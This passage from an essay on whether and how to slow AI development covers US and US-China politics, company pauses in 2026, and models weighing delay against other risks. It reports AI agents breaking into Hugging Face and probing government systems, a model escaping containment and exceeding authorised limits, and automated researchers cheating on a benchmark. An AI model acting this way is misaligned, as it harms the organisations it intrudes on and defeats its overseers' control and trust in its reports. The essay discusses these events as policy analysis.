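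The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that their victory and the public's worries have made a safety law more likely. CityNews lists several leading proposals, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Lawmakers had not agreed on which of these to pass or on whether federal rules should override state rules. The president, who can veto a bill, has also resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

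Sanders has gone further than most of his colleagues. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes his September bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the bill would let the government break up companies that violated it and imprison their executives for decades. He plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions. Courts would need to decide when a system met that definition, and developers and regulators could dispute it for years.

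### Agreements between states

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about its pace. In September 2026 the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

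Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). George Chen, a consultant who was in the city, thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with easy subjects might build trust (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

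A treaty to halt AI development, like the one MIRI's governance team has drafted, would require countries to agree on which systems are too dangerous, find out where AI chips are, check what people use them for, and decide what to do about any country that cheats. Counting chips is easier than inspecting research, so a limit on the computing power for each training run is an obvious starting point.

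But a fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer who obeys the limit could, after two years, train a system that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the treaty began. To keep capabilities constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year or restrict research on algorithms as well. Inspectors would need far more access to enforce a restriction on research, which would raise the same problem of inspection and secrecy that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

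### Commercial value, rivals and the spread of knowledge

Many people who worry about AI have thought it pointless to try to slow it down. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that the attempt would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. Others argue that if one country slows down, a less careful rival will overtake it, or that knowledge will spread until somebody builds a dangerous system anyway.

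In 2022 Katja Grace, who had earlier written the historical case studies for MIRI, replied to these arguments. She doubted that commercial value makes a technology unstoppable. People often give up valuable things out of caution, she argued, and a system that is likely to kill its makers has no value to them. They might still build it by mistake, or because they expect to profit long before the danger arrives. Her argument therefore depends on whether decision-makers believe in the danger.

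She answered the argument about rivals with a simple game. Two players each choose whether or not to build a weapon or a powerful AI system. A player who builds loses one point, and a player who builds alone also takes ten points from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose everything, which counts as a loss of ten points each. If neither builds, both score zero.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Both build | Only one builds |
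|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 each | 9 for the builder, −10 for the other |
| 50% | −6 each | −1 for the builder, −10 for the other |
| 100% | −11 each | −11 for the builder, −10 for the other |

If there is no chance of disaster, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. This is the usual picture of an arms race. If the chance of disaster is 50%, each does best by copying the other, so both will hold back if each trusts the other to do so. With these scores, building is always better when the chance is below 45%, copying is best between 45% and 90%, and neither player should build above 90%.

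Grace made up the numbers and stresses that the answer depends on them. The game shows that a rival's existence is not enough to justify a race. It also shows how much depends on beliefs, since a leader who puts the danger at 5% would still race. A president who sees little danger in superintelligence therefore has little reason to hold back. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" at the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November and said that his government opposed any attempt to "control or stifle" it.

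Grace argued that international cooperation can take forms other than the one people imagine, a treaty that everyone signs and is then tempted to break. Countries can separately adopt similar rules because they face the same danger, and researchers can avoid work that their colleagues consider shameful. She added that if the United States holds back from regulation only because of China, China could propose that both slow down. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and found the perhaps one hundred who replied much like researchers in America, though this is only slight evidence about their governments.

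The spread of knowledge is a stronger argument against stopping AI permanently than against delaying it. Grace accepted that people probably can't avoid very capable AI forever and that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years. She also thought that clumsy rules could slow AI effectively, since obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than improving it. She may be right about the overall pace, but clumsy rules can also hold back safety research or drive development to countries with fewer rules.

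One reader wrote that their view of a slowdown might depend on how popular it was, what the government wanted, and how hard companies would fight it. As of December 2026, public opinion is fairly encouraging for Grace's side, but the government's position is not. Companies' positions are mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for some limits, but Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

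### Technologies that people slowed or left unused

Grace's claim that people can leave a valuable technology alone has some historical support. Many countries forbid human cloning, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person since Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Voter opposition stopped or reversed the construction of nuclear power stations in several countries. Grace notes that public dislike also held back genetic engineering, although few who disliked it understood how it worked. She considers the limited spread of nuclear weapons another impressive case of coordination.

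Restraint was easier with these technologies than it is with AI. Few people wanted a cloned child, so a ban affected few people. A country that turned against nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead. Governments that agreed not to build nuclear weapons gave up something with no commercial use, and often had a powerful ally to protect them. An AI company that holds back, by contrast, loses customers to one that doesn't. Genetically engineered crops are perhaps the closest case, because farmers wanted them and companies were ready to sell them. But European governments could restrict these crops without fearing that a rival would gain a military advantage by growing them.

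Technology can also stall without anyone opposing it. According to Grace, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This counts against the idea that economic forces quickly bring every useful discovery into use. It is weaker evidence about AI, because investors had not yet seen what penicillin was worth, but they know what AI might earn.

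The length of a delay matters too. The voluntary halt before the Asilomar conference lasted less than a year, while the bans on human cloning have lasted for decades. We can learn little from either case about a technology that its developers are already selling. A fair count would also include technologies that people tried and failed to slow.

### The delays of 2026

Leading American companies delayed their own work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios reported that this partial pause lasted two weeks.

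OpenAI paused training again in late September, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports. In one case, its agents had found digital keys that gave access to data at the Department of Education, although they collected only public information. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* adds that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. A research model had also used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted about a week. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the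 model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on future models, a much shorter wait than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up part of the lost time.

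| Delay or restriction | Who decided | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of OpenAI's training, summer | The company | Hugging Face attack and escaped model | Two weeks |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September | The company | Agents' unauthorised activity | About a week |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | Results of internal tests | Indefinite |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | The company | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks |
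| Chinese companies' access to chips abroad | The US government | Closing a gap in export controls | While the rule lasts |

The federal government imposed only the last of these, to hold back a rival. It preferred voluntary promises from American developers. In September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, but it set no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI. CityNews reports that the accord left room for future regulation but that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

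Politics still seems to have played some part in the companies' decisions. Teknisk Ukeblad notes that politicians and technical experts were pressing AI developers to slow down when OpenAI paused in September. A company may delay a model to avoid provoking a stricter law, or to gain influence over the law it expects. The direct reasons are enough to explain OpenAI's pauses, because its agents had broken into other organisations and it had to secure them anyway. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, since it followed no incident. Amodei presented it as a first step towards the framework he wants Congress to adopt, so his political aims seem to have influenced at least its timing or its announcement.

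The two companies also disagree with Sanders and Irreplaceable about how much restraint to accept, but they agree that voluntary restraint puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused in September "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. A law requiring all American companies to wait could remove this disadvantage among them. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, though they were recovering from a fall the week before.

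### Did AI progress slow overall?

A delay at one company holds back the most advanced AI only until another company catches up. If the leader pauses for six weeks and its nearest rival is two weeks behind, the most advanced AI is delayed by two weeks and the leader loses its lead. If the rival is three months behind, the delay is the full six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which also limits how much one company's delay can slow the industry.

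Google kept releasing frontier models while OpenAI and Anthropic held some of theirs back. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Customers therefore continued to get new frontier models, but releases are poor evidence of the current pace of research, since a company may have trained a model months earlier.

Even if every leading developer had lost six weeks and recovered none of the time, AI would be about 1.4 months behind, less than a third of the delay from the two-year limit on computing power in the earlier example. The actual delay was probably shorter, because the pauses covered different companies at different times and some research continued throughout. OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity over time, which could help outsiders detect a slowdown if other companies did the same.

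Politics in 2026 may affect AI development most through decisions that governments have not yet made. Lawmakers are negotiating to add three bills on chip exports to defence legislation that must pass before the end of the year. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. The new Congress takes office in January, and Anthropic will decide that month whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training.

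## Would slower AI development lower the total risk?

When Anthropic postponed its next training run, it gave itself more time to prepare for a more capable system. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during a delay, and a well-aligned AI system might have helped to prevent it. Slower development therefore lowers the total risk only if the extra preparation reduces risk by more than the delay adds.

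People face transition risk once, when they go through a change such as the arrival of superintelligence. They face background risk every year that a dangerous situation lasts, such as the risk of nuclear war while rival states keep large arsenals. The distinction comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where he calls them "step risks" and "state risks" respectively. "Transition risk" is Ord's term, as Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

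### The delay calculation

Suppose transition risk is 10% if superintelligence arrives now and 8% if it arrives after ten more years of preparation. Suppose also that other dangers cause a background risk of *b* a year, which a safe superintelligence would end. To come through safely, humanity has to survive the wait and then the transition:

total risk after waiting = 1 − (1 − *b*)¹⁰ × 0.92

| Background risk per year | Total risk with no delay | Total risk with a ten-year delay |
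|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 8.9% |
| 0.22% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3% | 10% | 10.7% |

This calculation should count only the background risk that AI would end. If the background risk is 0.3% a year but half of it would continue even after a safe transition, waiting adds only 0.15 percentage points of risk a year, and the delay lowers the total risk after all.

Waiting another year lowers the total risk if the fall in transition risk, divided by the chance of a safe transition, is greater than that year's background risk. In the example, transition risk falls by 0.2 percentage points a year and the chance of a safe transition is about 90%, so the break-even background risk is 0.22% a year.

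A long delay can be worse than a short one. For example, a first decade of preparation might lower transition risk from 10% to 8%, and a second only to 7%, because researchers have already solved the easier problems. If background risk is 0.15% a year, the total risk is 10% with no delay, 9.4% after ten years and 9.8% after twenty. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He added that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks.

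### Two estimates with opposite results

In 2015 Beckstead estimated how faster AI development would affect the chance of human extinction by 2100. He used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, in which the median estimate of that chance was 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would make those other risks negligible once it arrived. On these assumptions, getting AI a year sooner removes about 0.16 points of other risk. That benefit would be cancelled if the faster development raised the risk from AI from 5% to about 5.16%.

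GiveWell's *Differential technological development* gives an example in which 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI. Losing one of those years adds an average of 0.125 percentage points, or 2.5% of the initial AI risk. On the survey's figures, getting AI a year sooner raises the total risk only if AI risk grows by more than 3.3% of its initial value, so faster AI makes extinction slightly less likely in this example. That limit falls to 1.2% if AI is as dangerous as everything else combined, and to 0.12% if it is ten times as dangerous. Beckstead didn't conclude that people should hurry, because the result is easy to reverse and he had little confidence in the survey's estimates. Tomasik commented that his own ratio of AI risk to other risks was close to ten, so the model still counted against speeding up AI.

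*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes much faster progress in safety. It puts the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50%, and guesses that each year of alignment research lowers this by one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, it puts the combined existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003% a year, about 300 times smaller than that yearly reduction. If these were the only other dangers, delaying superintelligence for a thousand years would add only about three percentage points of risk.

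The larger danger comes from other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens. The paper puts the risk from these at about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, the 8% comes to about 0.08 percentage points a year. The paper concludes that delaying AI tends to lower total risk if AI makes up a large share of it, and to raise total risk if AI's share is small.

| | Other risks add 0.08 points a year | Other risks add 0.16 points a year |
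|---|---|---|
| Safety research removes 1 point a year | Delay lowers total risk | Delay lowers total risk |
| Safety research removes 0.125 points a year | Delay lowers it slightly | Delay raises it slightly |

The estimates differ by a factor of two for other risks and by a factor of eight for safety progress. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Beckstead offered his figure for safety progress only as an illustration. Still, faster AI development lowers the total risk in only one of the four cases, and then only slightly.

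These yearly averages also leave out the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that AI carries a 10% transition risk and an engineered pathogen technology carries 8%, and that safe AI would remove the danger from pathogens. If AI comes first, the total risk is 10%. If the pathogens come first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 17.2%. A delay that put AI second would have to reduce AI's risk from 10% to about 2.2% to keep the total at 10%. But if AI would arrive in 2050 and the pathogen technology in 2060, a five-year delay would not add to the total risk in this way, because AI would still come first.

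### Speeding up everything

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider what happens if technology advances faster in every sector at once. They accept that this may raise the annual risk in the short run, but give two reasons to expect it to lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

One reason faster development could lower the total risk is that society spends less time at each level of technology. Suppose people have a weapon that could destroy civilisation but no defence against it, and that the risk is 0.2% a year. If developing the defence takes 50 years, the total risk over that period is 9.5%. If all research goes twice as fast, the defence takes 25 years and the total risk is 4.9%.

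The other reason is that richer societies will give up more for safety, so faster growth makes a safer period arrive sooner. Under the best policies, risk may rise as technology advances and then fall as people become rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Economists have proposed similar curves for pollution, which may grow while a country industrialises and shrink once it is rich.

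The argument for faster technological development has exceptions when policy fails in extreme ways or when acceleration itself adds to the risk. AI could be an exception of the second kind if companies that hurry release systems they can't control. The argument also assumes that every sector speeds up together, so it doesn't support speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace.

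Speed does not change the total risk if the danger comes only from transition risks of fixed size. If each of ten discoveries carries a one-time 1% risk, making all ten in half the time leaves the total at 9.6%.

### Differential progress

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biotechnology, they could promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that he offered this approach as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

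Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the proposal to ideas in 2012. In their sense, differential progress means speeding up knowledge that reduces risk relative to knowledge that increases it. They thought a good outcome from AI depended partly on solving problems in decision theory and value theory (the study of what is worth pursuing) before anyone built the first advanced system. Convergence Analysis suggests that differential progress should also include changes that aren't mainly intellectual, such as the spread of democracy, if they reduce risk.

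In 2014 Christiano said he considered differential intellectual progress about ten times as important as overall intellectual progress. He argued that people create nearly all the dangers that could permanently change their future. General progress helps people cope with those dangers but brings them forward at almost the same rate. If people in 1800 had suddenly had the technology of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but later events would mostly have happened the same way a hundred years sooner. The factor of ten is his judgement, not the result of a calculation. He also thought faster AI would greatly benefit people alive today.

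For someone choosing a field, this means asking how much the work advances safety and how much it hastens dangerous technology. Suppose a piece of research advances safety by *m* months and brings superintelligence forward by *n* months. If a month of preparation removes *s* points of risk and a month of waiting adds *b* points, then:

risk removed = *s* × *m* − (*s* − *b*) × *n*

If safety research removes 0.2 points of risk a year and other dangers add 0.1, work that advances safety but also hastens AI raises the total risk only if it hastens AI by more than twice as much as it advances safety. With the 2022 paper's figures, the threshold is about 1.1 times. With Beckstead's figures, there is no threshold, because hastening AI lowers the total risk even without any advance in safety.

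Decision theory and history do little to hasten AI, so their value depends almost entirely on whether they improve safety at all. Machine-learning safety research probably improves it more but may also bring release forward, as Critch feared. If political research helps governments delay a dangerous system, *n* is negative, which lowers total risk whenever preparation removes more risk than waiting adds. Work on pandemics or nuclear diplomacy lowers *b*, which reduces risk directly and makes it safer to give AI researchers more time.

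Convergence Analysis tentatively prefers speeding up protective work to obstructing dangerous work, partly because people like new technology and will resist attempts to stop it. This is a reason to try safety research before bans, but a weaker one when safety research can't handle a danger in time.

### A sudden jump

Delay could make the transition more dangerous if unused chips and better algorithms accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the delay ends. The 2022 paper adds that cheap hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford safety teams. Governments would find it harder to monitor them all. People would also have had less practice living with weaker systems.

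In the ten-year example with a background risk of 0.1%, the delay lowers total risk by about 1.1 percentage points. If a sudden jump makes the transition riskier by more than that, it cancels the benefit.

One reply is that a pause could also cover chip production, as the 2022 paper suggests, although manufacturers would have strong reasons to resist. Another is that development could be slowed without being stopped. Companies would then keep releasing somewhat better systems, and less unused capability would build up.

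### Less careful developers

If only careful developers slow down, a careless one may overtake them. Suppose a careful company's system carries an 8% risk after the ten-year delay, and a careless rival's carries 20%. With the same background risk, the delay lowers the total risk only if the rival's chance of finishing first is below about 9%.

This is a strong objection to a long delay by one company or country, but a much weaker one to a delay that binds everybody. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland accepts that if China is determined to race regardless, American developers should resume, but as slowly as they can without losing. Politicians may be unable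 to reach such an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to hold China back.

Even an agreement that binds everyone has dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of control, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. If governments exempted national security, work might move from companies to armed forces, where the public would see less of it. A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

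### Lost benefits

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery, which a patient may sensibly choose because refusing is also dangerous. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, provided it doesn't kill everyone. Under these assumptions, people alive today would live longer on average if it were built immediately than if it were never built, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

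Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety improves. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in his basic model is about eight months when the initial risk is 20% and a little over nine years when it is 50%.

These results don't show which pace minimises existential risk, because Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves that analysis for later. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered. If people have 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of them die of ordinary causes in each year of waiting. If delay is instead weighed only against a background existential risk of 0.08% a year, the best delay in the case with 20% initial risk grows from eight months to about 31 years. This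 delay lowers total existential risk from 20% to about 3%, provided that safety research keeps improving at the same rate.

The ten-year delay in the first example involves the same conflict. It lowers the chance of extinction by 1.1 points, which on average saves about 90 million of the 8 billion people now alive. But about 620 million people die in ten years at the present rate. If superintelligence would have prevented even a sixth of those deaths, the delay loses more present lives than it saves. Someone who gives much weight to future generations can still favour the delay, because extinction would also prevent all of their lives.

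Medical progress could reduce the harm of delaying superintelligence. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years might make sense. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

### The case for "an extra year or two"

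In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI has been advancing much faster because it increasingly helps to build its successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He fears that within 6–12 months a similar group could take over computers across the entire internet. He takes this position even though he feels the harm of delay personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years.

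He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't deceive people or attack computer systems to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can now study these faults in real systems. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gives them "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants them to do with the time: run their companies more reliably, improve alignment and interpretability, and test models more thoroughly.

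Bostrom also thinks extra time is most valuable when the dangerous system is nearly ready or already exists. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, safety research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after researchers have the finished system, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. With a 3% yearly discount on future benefits, the best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 5% and 16 months if it is 20%. He thinks people should decide when to launch partly from test results, waiting longer if the tests find problems. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to reach the stage where the system is ready or nearly ready sooner than would otherwise happen, whereas Amodei wants companies to slow down before that stage.

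A two-year delay adds little background risk, about 0.3 percentage points on Beckstead's figures and 0.16 on Ord's. It is therefore worthwhile if preparation lowers transition risk by even slightly more than that and nobody careless takes the lead. Amodei claims a much larger reduction. For two years to halve a 10% risk, safety research would have to remove 2.5 points a year, 20 times the figure in Beckstead's example and 2.5 times the 2022 paper's. His argument that better models make better research subjects is a reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't show that progress will be that fast.

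Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI helping them. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful practice and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most practical problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. Amodei maintains that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

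All three want slower development, but Anthropic's voluntary steps would delay it by far less than a year. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Its median estimate for the 60- to 90-day waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose is a delay of about two months in the full automation of AI research. Even if safety research removes one percentage point of risk a year, two more months of it would remove less than 0.2 points.

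## How do short timelines and automated research change the ranking?

The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would help some fields more than others. An engineer could design and test a new monitoring method in that time, while a theorist might still be looking for the right definitions. The ranking therefore depends on timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will reach a given capability. It also depends on how much of the research AI systems can do themselves.

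### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord says one reason to wait is that we see distant dangers less clearly. A researcher may spend ten years on the wrong danger, the wrong part of the right one, or something that others would have done anyway. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

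Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes, and skills or political influence gained early are useful for longer. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has "serial depth", meaning each stage must be finished before the next can begin. Ord is least sure about this last reason, because examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

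Of the four fields, decision theory probably requires the most steps that must happen in order, since researchers have to formalize a puzzle mathematically before engineers can apply the result. Theorists therefore need to start early, although they are also the most likely to find that real systems don't match their assumptions. History also suits the early years, because an account of the Baruch negotiations, for example, stays true when AI companies change their designs and can help people choose a direction.

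In policy work, training advisers and gaining influence are early tasks, while detailed rules can wait until officials know what kind of system the rules must cover. Most engineering should come late, because a method built for one design may fail on the next, as monitoring partly did with Astra. But Ord accepts that some early technical work is needed to find out whether a danger is credible and to give the field academic standing. One reader added that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, rather than the talkers attracted by discussing it.

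When Ord was writing, the median estimate in a survey of 174 experts was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Recruitment loses much of its advantage if human-level AI is closer than that. If a movement grows by 20% a year because its members recruit others, one extra member today becomes about 240 members in 30 years, but only about 2.5 in five years.

### Preparing for an early danger

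Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper on allocating work across time argues that people should put more work into scenarios where AI comes soon than the likelihood of those scenarios alone would justify. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on safety, so each extra year of work counts for more. That work has to be done by people working now, because people born later can help only if the danger comes late.

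He compares AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The value of work aimed at the early scenario, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios. Researchers at FHI estimated each of them:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the early scenario ÷ the later one | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the early scenario ÷ the later one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
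| Total work the later problem will receive ÷ the early one | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, which implies that work aimed at the early scenario is about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is less than a quarter as likely. With the extreme estimates, the product ranges from about an eighth to about 150.

This model assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. A second model assumes that it does, and that attention to both problems grows exponentially. The total amount of future work then cancels out, and the value of work on the early problem relative to the later one is the ratio of their likelihoods multiplied by the ratio of past work on the later problem to past work on the early one. The median estimate of the past-work ratio was 3, which gives a relative value of 0.66 and slightly favours the later scenario. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth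 to lie somewhere between the two models.

In the second model, preparing for an early danger becomes the better choice once the early scenario is more than a third as likely as the later one. If the two scenarios were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, it would be better by a factor of 15 in the first model and 3 in the second. The other estimates have probably changed too, since funders now pay for work on short timelines.

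Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid this work because they hate looking silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an early danger that never comes will seem to have wasted that time, even if preparing was a good bet.

### How soon?

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that many experts now think AI could transform society within the next few years. The organization's head of AI and biosecurity grants also expects such AI sooner than before, because capabilities have progressed rapidly and AI companies' revenue has grown. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years.

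The survey that Ord used supports the slow view, with a median forecast of 2050 among leading AI researchers. It is weak evidence now because it predates today's language models, but AI systems' difficulties with open-ended research, described below, are a more recent reason to doubt the shortest forecasts. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams spread their work across different timelines.

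The choice of forecast can reverse a ranking. Suppose a year of work in one field removes 3 millionths of existential risk, but only if very capable AI takes at least fifteen years to arrive. A year in another field removes 1.5 millionths if AI takes at least three. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the expected reductions in millionths are:

| | 20% chance of AI within ten years | 60% chance of AI within ten years |
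|---|---|---|
| Field needing fifteen years | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Field needing three years | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The slower field falls below the faster one once the chance of AI within ten years reaches about 44%, so it ranks lower whenever AI is more likely than not to arrive in that time. It could regain its place if governments delayed AI, or if AI systems could do its later years of work in a few months.

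### Research with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether AI systems can do one part of alignment research themselves. It covers ten known faults of language models, including deception, inventing claims, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five automated researchers based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, applied them to a small model, and read one another's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the search ran for up to 48 hours.

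Three to five tests measured each fault, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. Methods also failed if they made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Chen and colleagues kept one more test hidden from the automated researchers. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

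For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The automated researchers beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest favoured the automated researchers, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the automated researchers' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy attempts. But each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

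In a preliminary follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit covering the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore help correct known faults in a stronger one. Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks.

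They also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. Most of it involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but a few attempts tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the methods the paper reports as successes came from cheating. More capable automated researchers that tried hard to avoid detection could be much more difficult to catch.

### Research without a score

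The same model did badly when the task did not define what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

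They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

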